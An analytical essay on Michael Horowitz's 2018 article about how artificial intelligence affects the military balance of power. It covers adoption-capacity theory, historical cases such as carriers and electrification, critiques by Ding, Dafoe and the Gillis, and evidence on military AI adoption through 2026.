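# Michael Horowitz's "Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power" (2018)

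## The article, its question and the theory behind it

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* is an article by the political scientist Michael C. Horowitz, published in the Texas National Security Review in May 2018. It is about how artificial intelligence affects the balance of power, meaning the distribution of military and economic strength among states. Horowitz directs Perry World House, an international affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, and is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. He was deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities from 2022 to 2024, according to the introduction to the Texas National Security Review's 2026 podcast interview *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*.

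Horowitz asked what advances in AI would mean for international competition and relative military power. He doubted that the technology was decisive by itself, though he noted that some prominent statements came close to treating it that way. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin had said that whoever led in AI "will become the ruler of the world", and Elon Musk had warned that unchecked growth in the technology could set off a third world war. Horowitz argued that how armed forces reorganize to use AI would matter more than who has the best algorithms. The size of any lead would depend on whether the useful military kinds of AI grow out of commercial technology, which rivals can copy quickly, or out of research that only militaries do. He thought the main danger for the United States was complacency. It could lose its advantage to others, as the Royal Navy did after inventing the aircraft carrier.

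### Adoption-capacity theory

That answer comes from a theory about how new ways of fighting spread. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argued that a state that wants to adopt a military innovation needs the money to buy or build the equipment and an organization able to change how it recruits, trains and operates. He called this adoption-capacity theory. He applied it to major military innovations, meaning large changes in the conduct of war and not just new devices. He dated an innovation's spread from its "demonstration point", when a first user shows the world roughly what it can do. For the atomic bomb this was Hiroshima. Other states may then adopt the innovation, look for a way to counter it, ally with a state that has it, or move toward neutrality.

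Horowitz judges the financial demand, which he calls financial intensity, mainly by the cost of a single unit, such as one carrier or one bomb. He considers the demand lower if the underlying technology also has civilian uses.

Organizational capital, a military's ability to change its tasks, careers, training and structure, is harder to measure. Horowitz estimates it from three indicators, which a student reviewer describes in Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* (2018). The first is how narrowly the organization defines its job, which he judges from internal documents. (The US Marines define theirs more broadly than the US Army does.) The second is how much it spends on experiments with disruptive ideas, according to its budgets. The third is its age, counted from the most recent change of regime or defeat in a major war, on the view that organizations become less flexible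 as they get older. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, dispute that age is a fair measure of flexibility. Horowitz bases the amount of organizational capital an innovation requires on how much the first mover had. A state should then succeed if it has more money and organizational capital than the innovation requires.

Both demands slow an innovation's spread. Horowitz wrote in *The diffusion of military power*, the dissertation behind the book, that as the unit cost rises and commercial uses become scarcer, fewer states adopt an innovation and alliances become more attractive. Fewer actors also adopt it if recruitment, training and doctrine all have to change. Expensive innovations favor states that are already rich and strong, but innovations that require upheaval can hurt those states, because their bureaucracies are inflexible, and can shift power toward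 smaller, nimbler actors. The Yale Review of International Studies reviewer adds that the more reorganization an innovation takes, the longer the first mover's advantage is likely to last. Crossing the two demands gives four combinations.

| Money needed | Reorganization needed | How it spreads | Who gains | Case in the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Slowly, to very few | A rich state that can also reorganize, and for a long time | Carrier warfare |
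| High | Low | Slowly, held back by cost | States already wealthy and powerful | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Unevenly, since many can pay but few can change | Young and flexible actors, at the expense of established ones | Suicide bombing |
| Low | Low | Fast and widely | Newcomers, since the first mover's lead is short | None |

The book's remaining case, the battleship, is in the middle on both counts. None of the cases is low on both, so the bottom row extends the rules beyond the evidence Horowitz collected for them. Horowitz does not put AI in that row; he expects military AI to require significant reorganization however it spreads. The missing evidence matters for AI because software that anyone can copy seems at first to belong there.

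Nuclear weapons fit the theory well, at least at the level of the whole system. In his review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* for Strategic Studies Quarterly, Albert Chavez quotes Horowitz's finding that they "traditionally widened the gap between the major powers and other states". The bomb was enormously expensive, but even a crude one gave its owner great power and required little reorganization of the army. Many states that could have paid for one chose the protection of the United States instead. The cost also falls over time, as knowledge spreads and more scientists gain nuclear experience, so an innovation can move from one row of the table toward another.

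Suicide bombing is a useful test for the opposite reason. Almost any armed group can afford it, so organization should explain which groups adopt it. Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), found that well-established groups such as the Provisional IRA, the Basque group ETA and the Palestine Liberation Organization did not adopt it in the short or medium term. Al-Qaeda, which had no operational habits to unlearn, did adopt it, but money and committed members were not enough, and it first had to send people to learn from Hezbollah.

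A theory of capacity leaves out differences in what states want. The Yale Review of International Studies reviewer points to North Korea, which got nuclear weapons with one of the poorest economies in the world, and to South Korea, which gave up its program once the United States extended its nuclear protection. Horowitz replies that threats may explain which states try but cannot explain which succeed, and that capacity is a necessary part of the explanation, not all of it. This seems right, though incomplete. The falling cost of the bomb helps explain how North Korea could build one, but not why a poor state persisted while richer ones never started. Anyone applying the theory to AI needs a separate account of states' motives.

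### The aircraft carrier

The aircraft carrier is the case Horowitz returns to most often in the 2018 article, and it shows two ways of failing. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918. It was also the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and it saw the new ship mostly as a way to launch aircraft that could spot for the battleships' guns. The US and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship. They worked out that a carrier could be a mobile airfield with its own striking power, and this changed naval warfare.

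In the theory's terms, Britain had the technology first and could pay for it, but was unwilling to let the carrier replace the battleship as the core of the navy. A spotting aircraft helps a battleship admiral do his existing job better, but a mobile airfield makes much of that job, and the career that led to it, less important. Britain had faced a milder version of this problem with its own dreadnought battleships, which were so far ahead of older ships that Germany, with no large outdated fleet to remake, could start to close the gap.

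By the Cold War, the purpose of carriers was clear, but operating them was difficult. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. Horowitz attributes this to the difficulty of systems integration, since a crew has to run the ship, launch and recover aircraft, and coordinate both with the rest of the fleet. According to Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a magazine summary of Horowitz's book, the Soviet navy had funds and experts who had studied Germany's experience, but still could not build a carrier comparable to the American ones. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that China had been working on carrier operations for two decades and was only beginning to be good at them.

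Most other navies did not try to operate carriers. They bought submarines and anti-ship missiles, which can threaten carriers, or relied on the United States. A navy without carriers has therefore not necessarily tried and failed to adopt them. The Soviet case matters because the attempt is documented.

How exclusive carrier warfare looks also depends on how adoption is defined. The Yale Review of International Studies reviewer objects that Horowitz counts only something close to an American carrier group as adoption, which makes France a non-adopter even though it has the Charles de Gaulle, a fully working but slightly smaller carrier. If adoption were measured by degree, the innovation would have spread further than he allows. But the objection does not affect the contrast between Britain and its two rivals, which depends on what the navies thought a carrier was for, not on how large a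 ship had to be to count.

### Why AI is an enabler and not a weapon

Horowitz classes AI as an enabling technology, like electricity and the internal combustion engine. He sorts technologies by their basic use. A telegraph connects people, a missile damages a target, and a railroad moves goods and troops. Electricity does none of these things by itself but goes into many machines that do. AI is therefore unlike an aircraft carrier, which is one kind of ship that a navy can cost, crew and debate the role of. Horowitz was correcting how people in defense talked about AI, especially in discussions of the "Third Offset", a Pentagon initiative to preserve American superiority through emerging technologies. Those discussions could make AI sound like a new munition.

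Horowitz gives three broad military uses of AI. It can direct machines, so that tanks, aircraft or ships act without a person steering them, even remotely. This includes controlling drone swarms. It can interpret information, as in Project Maven, the Pentagon program to automate the analysis of drone video. It can also support command and control, where several overlapping systems would work through large amounts of data, make forecasts and direct the actions of people or other algorithms. Project Maven shows most clearly why Horowitz insists on the word "enabler", because picking out objects in drone video is much the same computing task as tagging vacation photos.

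An enabler such as AI has no single unit cost, and the amount of reorganization it requires differs from one application to the next. An air force can adopt software that sorts its video with little reorganization, but replacing piloted aircraft with swarms would require much more. Adoption-capacity theory therefore has to be applied to one use of AI at a time, and "who will win at AI?" is too coarse a question for it. In the Texas National Security Review interview, Horowitz still called AI a general-purpose technology, thought it could be in every military system within a decade, and said that people too often skip the question of where, how and for what use.

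### From a technology to a military innovation

Horowitz also denies that AI is a military innovation. He reserves that term for a significant change in how a military organizes itself and fights, made to turn its capabilities into power more effectively. A technology can be part of such a change but is almost never enough on its own. In the mid-19th century, every country in Europe had access to railroads, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. Prussia innovated by being the first to combine them into a way of projecting power rapidly, and other armies then reorganized to do the same.

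Horowitz wrote in 2018 that no military had yet used AI in a way that would meet this standard. Its use in war, he wrote, had not even reached the stage of the first tanks in the First World War, let alone the combined-arms warfare that Germany later built around them. This was a problem for his theory, which deals with mature innovations. Applying it requires a demonstration point, a known unit cost and a first mover whose organization sets the standard, and military AI had none of these. Horowitz therefore adapted the theory, using it less to forecast than to identify what still had to be found out, which he put as three questions.

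Horowitz asks how AI might change the character of warfare, meaning the dominant way to fight and win with the tools, organizations and political systems of a period. The same technology can have opposite effects depending on who has it. Machine guns helped the attacker when only one side had them, but once both sides had them, along with barbed wire, they contributed to the stalemate in the trenches.

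Horowitz asks how different militaries will use AI and what their bureaucracies will prevent, taking the aircraft carrier as his model. He adds that commanders have to trust a system before they will use it, and that this trust depends partly on how complex the system is and whether they can predict and explain its behavior.

Horowitz also asks how the technology will spread. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, had suggested that states copy one another's military technology quickly, but later research found the process far more complicated. Horowitz looks first at cost. Creating an advanced algorithm can take a lot of expensive computing, but the finished product is software and spreads easily. He then looks at commercial demand. Railroads spread fast because merchants wanted them, and no army kept a lasting advantage in them. Very few states still have stealth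 aircraft technology, which is expensive and complex and has no civilian market.

### Narrow AI and the next two decades

Horowitz limited the article's argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for a deliberately constrained task, such as DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo. He placed narrow AI at one end of a continuum and superintelligent general AI at the other. He left general AI outside the article's scope, apart from a short remark on whether being first to develop it would matter. He thought narrow applications were the most likely to affect militaries over the next two decades.

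Horowitz made this choice because experts disagreed about anything more ambitious. He reports that in a 2017 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, only half expected AI to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049, and about three quarters thought it could take until 2090. By late 2026, AI had advanced much faster than these dates implied. Single general-purpose models were writing prose, programming for hours and proving long-open theorems, which puts them well outside the article's category of narrow AI.

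## How military AI spreads and which states gain

Adoption-capacity theory starts with the unit cost of an innovation, which for AI depends on whether a state is creating an algorithm or copying one. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz uses the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed American drone that a pilot flies remotely. An autonomous Reaper would differ only in its software. Training that software is the expensive part, and more complex algorithms take more computing hardware to train. Once trained, the algorithm needs far less computing power and can run without the machines that trained it.

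Horowitz ties the spread of AI to the price of computing, because a country that can't get hold of a trained algorithm must pay something like the full price of training one. Using a copy of an existing algorithm costs almost nothing, whereas the second navy to build an aircraft carrier pays roughly what the first did. If computing keeps getting cheaper, countries with advanced technology companies will gain AI capabilities sooner than countries without them. If it remains too expensive for companies in most countries, AI will spread only through trade, agreements between governments, or espionage, and the innovators will keep their advantage for longer.

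### If military AI is dual-use

Horowitz's first scenario is the one in which gaps between militaries narrow. The argument has four premises:

1. Commercial demand drives the development of AI.
2. The algorithms that militaries need are closely related to civilian ones.
3. Technology with a commercial market spreads faster than technology that only militaries buy.
4. The faster a technology spreads, the shorter the first-mover advantage.

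It follows that the gap in military capability should shrink, both between the United States and China and among other states.

To show the commercial demand for AI, Horowitz cites forecasts of how much work machines might take over. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated in 2017 that automation would disrupt the jobs of about 400 million people by 2030, and Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk. Horowitz's argument depends on companies believing there is money in AI, which they plainly did, rather than on these forecasts being right.

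Civilian and military algorithms are most clearly linked in image recognition. Google worked with the Pentagon on Project Maven's drone-video software, and Horowitz took this as a sign that militaries would need the same engineers as technology companies, which pay better. AI also spreads because companies sell it abroad, competitors copy whatever is profitable, and many developers publish their work, as Google did with its TensorFlow software in 2015. Horowitz thought companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders in AI or at least fast followers.

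If no one can hold a lead in quality for long, advanced militaries will end up with similarly good systems. Horowitz expects them to compete on numbers instead, with larger forces of cheaper machines.

The conclusion also depends on a military being able to turn the technology into fighting power once it obtains it. The four premises leave this step out, and Horowitz does not take it for granted.

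### If military AI is exclusive

In Horowitz's other scenario, military algorithms are not closely related to civilian ones. A battle management system, which would coordinate a whole operation at machine speed, has no obvious civilian counterpart, and the closest he can think of is an AI that runs an entire factory. Companies and universities already have algorithms for drone swarms, but a military swarm has to reorganize itself in real time as the enemy shoots parts of it down, and it has to work with satellites, crewed aircraft and other sensors.

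Even image recognition needs extra protection in military use, because an enemy may try to defeat it through electronic warfare, hacking or spoofing (sending false signals to deceive it). Some components may not be for sale, and some of the knowledge needed to build them is classified. A country could therefore have an excellent commercial AI industry and still be unable to produce the most important military systems.

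Horowitz thinks a strong commercial sector could make even specialized military AI easier to copy than stealth technology, which he calls an outlier, harder to copy than almost anything else in the past few hundred years. In another essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he expects first-mover advantages to be limited in most applications because AI is a general-purpose technology.

High computing costs could also concentrate power. If only a few companies and governments could afford to train the best algorithms, the strongest states would pull ahead even if military and civilian algorithms were nearly identical. Dual-use AI would therefore narrow the gap between states only if it were also affordable, or if those who could afford it shared it.

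### The likely gainers

Horowitz discusses the states one at a time and does not rank them. The table puts his expectations side by side. The entries for Russia under dual-use AI and rich states under exclusive AI are extrapolations from his reasoning.

| State or group | Dual-use AI | Militarily exclusive AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Finds it harder to keep a lead | Can gain a lasting lead, but loses more if it fails to adapt |
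| China | Closes part of the gap | Could gain in the Asia-Pacific by developing or using battle management sooner |
| Russia | Can adapt what others develop | Remains one of a few competitors |
| Fast followers, such as Singapore | Stay close behind the leaders | Mostly shut out |
| Rich states with few soldiers, such as Australia and Israel | Replace soldiers with machines | Have the same incentive, but depend more on allies for the best systems |

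The last group, which includes Australia, Canada and many European countries, has plenty of capital but struggles to recruit soldiers. Replacing people with machines therefore helps these countries more than it helps a country with a large army, and they can benefit without overtaking anyone. When Horowitz wrote, Israel was already paying for AI to predict rocket launches and analyze video.

Russia's place among the leaders is the least secure. Horowitz includes it because it is a great military power that was investing heavily and reportedly planned to guard its missile bases with autonomous vehicles. But its commercial AI industry is far smaller than America's or China's. Whether that matters depends on how much a military needs from the civilian economy.

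### Electricity in the British and Russian militaries

In a 2021 preprint, *Engines of Power*, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe proposed the industrial dependency hypothesis, which holds that a general-purpose technology favors the militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. The *European Journal of International Security* published a revised version in 2023 with more evidence on Britain.

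They define a general-purpose technology as one that keeps improving, finds uses almost everywhere, and delivers its full benefits only when other technologies change along with it. Buying one electric dynamo, in their example, does not count as electrification. Most uses of such a technology are civilian, so most of the money and skilled people are in civilian industry. A military can train a few specialists for one application, but for hundreds it needs engineers, suppliers and technical standards that it cannot create by itself.

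Before the First World War, a US Army electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The Army's coastal forts used direct current while industry was moving to alternating current. The Army eventually followed industry because keeping separate systems was expensive.

To test the hypothesis, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain and Russia, which were both major powers. Russia's military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and subsidized domestic industry. It had good electric mines, which damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1904 it was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat. But Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Russian industry imported its high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, and could not make them when the First World War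 cut off supplies.

By 1914 about half of Britain's battle fleet could aim and fire its guns from a central position, and during World War I British radio intelligence tracked German communications at sea. By contrast, one of the two main Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914 had 25 telephones and a few manual Morse machines. The Germans had access to detailed Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

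Ding and Dafoe use submarines as a control case to test whether Russia lagged because it was poorer than Britain in general. Submarines entered service in the same period and also disrupted naval warfare, but they had few other uses and needed a much narrower group of experts. If general backwardness were the cause, Russia should have been just as far behind in submarines.

Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes were as good as foreign ones. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant vessels, and Russia's Bars class sank eight in 1916 and 1917. Russian submarines sank or captured another 25 ships in the Black Sea. Russia also launched the world's first submarine minelayer, in 1912.

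Submarines are an imperfect control because they depended on electric batteries and motors, so they were partly an application of the technology they are supposed to be compared with. According to the preprint, Russia relied on Germany for diesel-electric engines, a weakness that the war exposed. This fits the idea of industrial dependency, but it makes the submarine a poor way to isolate it. Counts of ships sunk are also hard to interpret without knowing how many submarines were on patrol and for how long. The case still shows that a determined military with a few excellent specialists could fail to electrify.

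Ding and Dafoe accept that one case cannot establish a general rule. They add that AI differs from electricity, for instance in its autonomy, and that military competition has changed since the 19th century. They also expect long delays. If AI followed electricity's timetable, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its military effects might not mature until around the 2050s. AI's rapid technical progress since then does not refute this, because they distinguish a technology's progress from its adoption by armed forces.

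Ding and Dafoe acknowledge in a note to the preprint that leveling is only one of Horowitz's scenarios, and that he also allows for exclusive military research and prohibitive computing costs. Horowitz also expects countries with advanced information economies to be the leaders or fast followers, so his disagreement with Ding and Dafoe is narrower than it first appears. They add a reason why commercial AI might fail to level the field even if it is cheap and available. The follower needs a wide pool of ordinary AI engineers to adapt general models to many military tasks, which Ding and Dafoe think matters more than having star researchers.

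Their hypothesis implies that the United States and China, which both have large AI industries, would pull ahead of states that lack one. It does not clearly favor the United States over China, and it casts doubt on whether Russia would gain in either of Horowitz's scenarios.

### Why complex weapons resist copying

Other critics focus on weapons rather than the economy. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that weapons are now too complex for rising states to catch up cheaply by imitation. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 had 5.6 million by 2015. Each added part can interfere with the others, and small errors can be disastrous.

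Copying such a machine takes specialized laboratories, test facilities and production tools, as well as tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. A spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. Imperial Germany did quickly match Britain's Dreadnought battleship, but at a time when civilian factories could more easily switch to military work. China has had much more trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite foreign investment, trade and extensive cyber espionage. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, and that its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

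This argument is persuasive about aircraft but less so about algorithms. Someone who steals a blueprint may lack the skill to build from it, whereas a copy of a trained model behaves like the original. Someone who stole the software of an autonomous Reaper would have everything the software learned in training, but would still need an aircraft, sensors and data links that worked with it. That need supports Horowitz's point about systems integration, but it doesn't make the algorithm itself hard to copy. In *Imitation, innovation, disruption*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) do use their argument to challenge the hope that AI will give weaker states a cheap way around NATO's strengths, but they apply it especially to ships and aircraft meant for contested environments.

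Their main modern case is also a stealth aircraft, the kind of technology Horowitz had called exceptional. And states do not always need to match the best weapon. In the same interview, Mauro Gilli said that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded away. Russia and Ukraine have since used cheap drones in enormous numbers, most of them nothing like a Reaper. The complexity argument explains why few states can equal the leader's best equipment, but it is less useful for predicting which states can get something good enough.

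### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Commercial demand does drive AI, and the link between commercial AI and military systems has become closer than Horowitz described in 2018. Elbaum (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that the Pentagon's most advanced systems, including Maven and the defense company Anduril's Lattice, depend on models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For these uses, the military is building on civilian algorithms rather than developing similar ones of its own.

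Commercial AI has also spread quickly, at least to China. Elbaum cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the gap between the top American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard narrowed from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. Arena ranks models by which answers users prefer, so its scores are weak evidence of the gap in military AI. It also covers only models that companies make available, and by late 2026 the leading American laboratories had stronger unreleased models.

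Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the clearest example of AI that is cheap to copy. By late 2026 the best of them were Chinese and some months behind the strongest American models. A government that could never have trained such a model can now run one and adapt it. The ability to produce leading models has spread much less. So far, none of the four countries that Horowitz named as possible homes for leaders or fast followers has joined the United States and China in producing them.

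The United States uses export controls to try to limit China's access to computing power. It began banning exports of high-end chips in 2022, and by June 2026 Congress was advancing a bill to restrict chipmaking equipment as well. The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed anyway, though it might have narrowed faster without the controls.

Elbaum gives much of the credit to distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Training a leading model from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, and distillation avoids part of that expense. He cites a 2023 Stanford project that cost $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama model. This comparison overstates the savings, because the Stanford team started with a Llama model that Meta had already trained and then trained it further on answers from an OpenAI model.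 The $600 paid only for this last step.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese AI, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The extent of this reliance matters for the balance of power because a company that depends on distillation can follow closely but needs someone else's better model to learn from, while one with its own research and engineers could take the lead.

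Distillation is also a route that Horowitz did not list. A follower can imitate a model by asking it enough questions, without stealing or reinventing the algorithm. This works because companies sell access to their models, so it particularly speeds the spread of commercial AI. A rival cannot question a battle management system on a classified network. Elbaum's proposed remedy would widen this difference between how commercial and military AI spread. He wants the Pentagon to get some new models before the public does and to refine them continually with fresh data from the field. This would add an exclusively military layer to a dual-use model, and rivals would find that layer much harder to copy than the model underneath.

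## Why having the technology is not enough

Two militaries can have the same algorithms and get very different results, depending on how well they design their forces, training and plans around the technology. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz wrote that even if the United States, China and Russia reached similar levels of basic AI capacity within a decade, how they used it would matter most for their military power. The faster AI spreads, the stronger this argument becomes, because the great powers then differ less in their access to it.

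Horowitz's most extreme example is the Battle of France in 1940. Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft that could in theory have supported troops on the ground. Germany combined them in a new way of fighting, blitzkrieg, and overwhelmed an advanced opponent. The case shows that similar equipment does not guarantee a similar result. It is weaker evidence of how much blitzkrieg itself contributed, because a single campaign does not show how much was due to Allied mistakes and luck.

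### How leading militaries fall behind

In Horowitz's account, an innovation is hard to adopt when it changes what a military sees as its main task or lowers the status of the people who run it. The officers who would have to approve the change are often the ones who would lose by it. In an air force led by fighter pilots, flying fighters is how officers reach the top ranks, and swarms of drones could make it an ordinary job. Horowitz thought the US Air Force's hesitation about drones already showed this effect. Success makes the problem worse, because it is hard to argue for major change in a military that believes it is ahead, and it may not discover that it is wrong until it fights a war.

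Project Maven's image analysis posed no such threat because it didn't change the high-status jobs. Horowitz calls this a sustaining technology, a term from business research for one that helps an organization do its existing work better. Battle management software, by contrast, would require a military to create new specialties and to recruit, train and promote people who understand both operations and algorithms. Horowitz takes the point about promotion from the political scientist Stephen Rosen, who found that militaries adopt innovations when experts in the new field can rise to senior rank.

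Theo Farrell's research on the Irish Army after independence showed that militaries often copy the outward form of stronger ones even when it does not suit them. A small air force might therefore buy a few advanced crewed jets when a large fleet of cheap drones would serve it better. This tendency weakens the expectation that fast followers will gain whenever AI is easy to obtain.

Maven's later history mostly fits Horowitz's distinction. After thousands of employees protested, Google announced in 2018 that it would not renew its contract, but the program continued, and its main product is now the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official cited in Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), computer vision raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and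 adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000. The military used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran, in which US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

That is about 340 strikes a day, far below 5,000, which suggests that finding targets no longer limited the campaign. Steckler, a researcher at GovAI and a former Army aviation officer, concludes that AI made the airstrikes faster and more numerous but did not bring strategic success or change how the United States fights. A sustaining technology should have about this effect. But Maven has also moved from tagging images toward helping people choose targets, which is closer to battle management, and the military made this change by adding software to a familiar process. Some of the uses that Horowitz expected to be disruptive may be adopted the same way, in steps too small to provoke much resistance.

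### Swarms and "precise mass"

Since the Second World War, advanced militaries have bought fewer but better and more expensive weapons. Horowitz thought swarms might make quantity important again. If algorithms can coordinate many cheap drones and sensors at machine speed, the attacker can accept losing most of them, while the defender may lose an aircraft or ship that took years to build. He added that in the near to medium term, the best use of AI might still be to improve the platforms militaries already had.

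Horowitz later called the combination of large numbers and accuracy "precise mass". Militaries once had to choose between many inaccurate weapons and a few accurate ones, but cheap guidance makes that choice less necessary. He discussed the idea in relation to Ukraine's drones in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, and in May 2026 he published *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There* on War on the Rocks.

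Ukraine deploys about 9,000 drones a day, according to Steckler, so numbers clearly matter again. But this has happened largely without the algorithms Horowitz expected to cause it. Most of the drones are cheap "first-person-view" models that a pilot steers through a video link. Swarming is immature and still needs at least one pilot. In January 2026, the head of The Fourth Law, a company that makes drone autonomy systems, called claims about swarming "overstated".

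AI helps more narrowly, by improving navigation. The Fourth Law sells a $300 guidance module that keeps a drone on course, and Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Precision remains low. Cheap manufacturing and people have a larger effect than AI. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. Precise mass in this form does little for rich countries that are short of soldiers, though Horowitz had expected them to benefit from replacing people with machines. They would gain only when one person can control many drones.

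### Measuring flexibility in advance

An explanation based on organization can easily become circular if a military is judged flexible or rigid only by whether it adopted AI. Horowitz himself warned of this in arguments from military culture, since it is hard to know whether an organization can adopt a technology until it has tried. He suggested looking for separate measures of openness to new ideas, and pointed to Emily Goldman's work on the Ottoman Empire.

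Horowitz's indicators help predict whether a military can adopt an innovation, because a researcher can record the military's age, its spending on experiments and how it defines its task before the outcome is known. It is harder to judge in advance how much flexibility an innovation requires, because in 2018 swarms and AI battle management had no first mover whose experience could serve as a guide.

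Horowitz's statistical study of 233 terrorist groups found that younger groups were more likely to adopt suicide bombing. Gilli and Gilli argue in *Authors' Response* that size would be a better measure of flexibility than age. Horowitz had borrowed the language of disruptive innovation from the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who wrote about the difficulties of large firms and gave examples of old firms that adapted and young ones that did not.

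Critics also object to how Horowitz calculated a group's age. He subtracted its founding year from 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year counted as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the September 11 attacks. Those groups may have been more flexible, or they may have formed at a time when many militants already wanted to use the tactic.

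The Gillis quote Horowitz's reply that Christensen was only one influence. He says the theory draws explicitly on Rebecca Henderson's research into companies making photolithographic equipment, and that size is "inappropriate" for testing it. He thinks the important question is whether a group formed before or after suicide bombing began, which he dates to 1981. He also ran new tests that accounted for when groups stopped operating. The Gillis answer that Henderson counted both size and age as handicaps, and that one of Horowitz's footnotes had suggested size might matter if the data were available.

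The 1981 dividing line is an improvement because it ties age to a particular innovation. But a group founded in 1987 spent its early years watching others carry out suicide attacks, so it had more chance to imitate them, however flexible it was internally. The Gillis add that Horowitz treats every group that did not adopt the tactic as unable to, when some may not have wanted to. When they controlled for how mechanized each group's enemy was, a rough measure of the incentive to use suicide attacks, age lost statistical significance in seven of nine models. Horowitz objects that armored vehicles have little to do with attacks on police stations and bases. The Gillis accept that the measure is imperfect and that organization matters for other innovations, including drones.

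The dispute affects what the theory predicts about AI. In the theory, a major defeat resets a military's age. If Vietnam counts as one, the US military is younger than China's, whose regime dates from 1949; otherwise it is much older. Both militaries are among the largest in the world, so neither has an obvious advantage in size. These indicators therefore cannot yet show which military will adapt better, and evidence about budgets, promotions and actual programs is more useful.

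### The United States since 2018

In 2018 Horowitz saw a gap between what American leaders said about AI and what they bought. Senior officers spoke of a networked force, and units were experimenting. But when the Navy had money for a new carrier drone, it chose the MQ-25, a tanker that refuels crewed aircraft such as the F-35. It passed over an armed and possibly stealthy drone based on the X-47B, a demonstrator that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. The armed drone could have done part of fighter pilots' job instead of extending their range. Horowitz wrote that the decision might come to look like "the canary in the coal mine". The choice fits his theory, although the Navy could have had practical reasons for wanting a tanker.

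The Pentagon has since moved toward armed drones. In July 2026, the Air Force completed the first live-fire test of a collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet that accompanies crewed fighters. The aircraft tested, Anduril's YFQ-44A, is the kind of large system for which Steckler thinks capable autonomy is within reach. It goes further than the MQ-25 because it can carry weapons. But the fighter pilot remains at the center of the formation, so the aircraft does not yet test whether the Air Force would accept drones that replace its pilots.

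The Pentagon's attempt to buy cheap drones in bulk went worse. In 2023 it launched the Replicator initiative to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, most of them Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each. Most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy. The money came from the services' existing budgets, so the services insisted on their usual contracts, and a committee of the service branches chose the aircraft. Units received the drones without new doctrine for using them.

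In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy calling for an "AI-first" force. The strategy makes much the same distinction as Horowitz did, stating that becoming such a force "requires more than integrating AI into existing workflows". In a study published that August, Steckler identifies eight barriers that will make the strategy difficult to carry out: unsolved technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and the time people take to approve the use of force.

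Steckler's best evidence on culture comes from Army helicopters. In 2006 a task force in Iraq paired Apaches with drones, and according to its commander the share of successful missions rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. The task force kept changing its equipment and assigned each aircraft according to the mission. From 2014 the Army instead put Shadow drones under helicopter units, mainly to scout for Apache pilots. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apache could handle. Some units left their drones at home when they deployed, but the Army kept the program until 2025 and continued to praise it in print after announcing its end. Steckler's own squadron won an award as the Army's best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

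This is close to the mechanism in Horowitz's theory, including the general who warned in 2016 that buying more drones would mean "taking away from manned platforms". It also adds to the theory. The Army adopted a new system but kept a bad version of it because officers gained more by reporting success than by admitting failure. A military can therefore own the technology, train people to use it and count as an adopter while getting very little from it.

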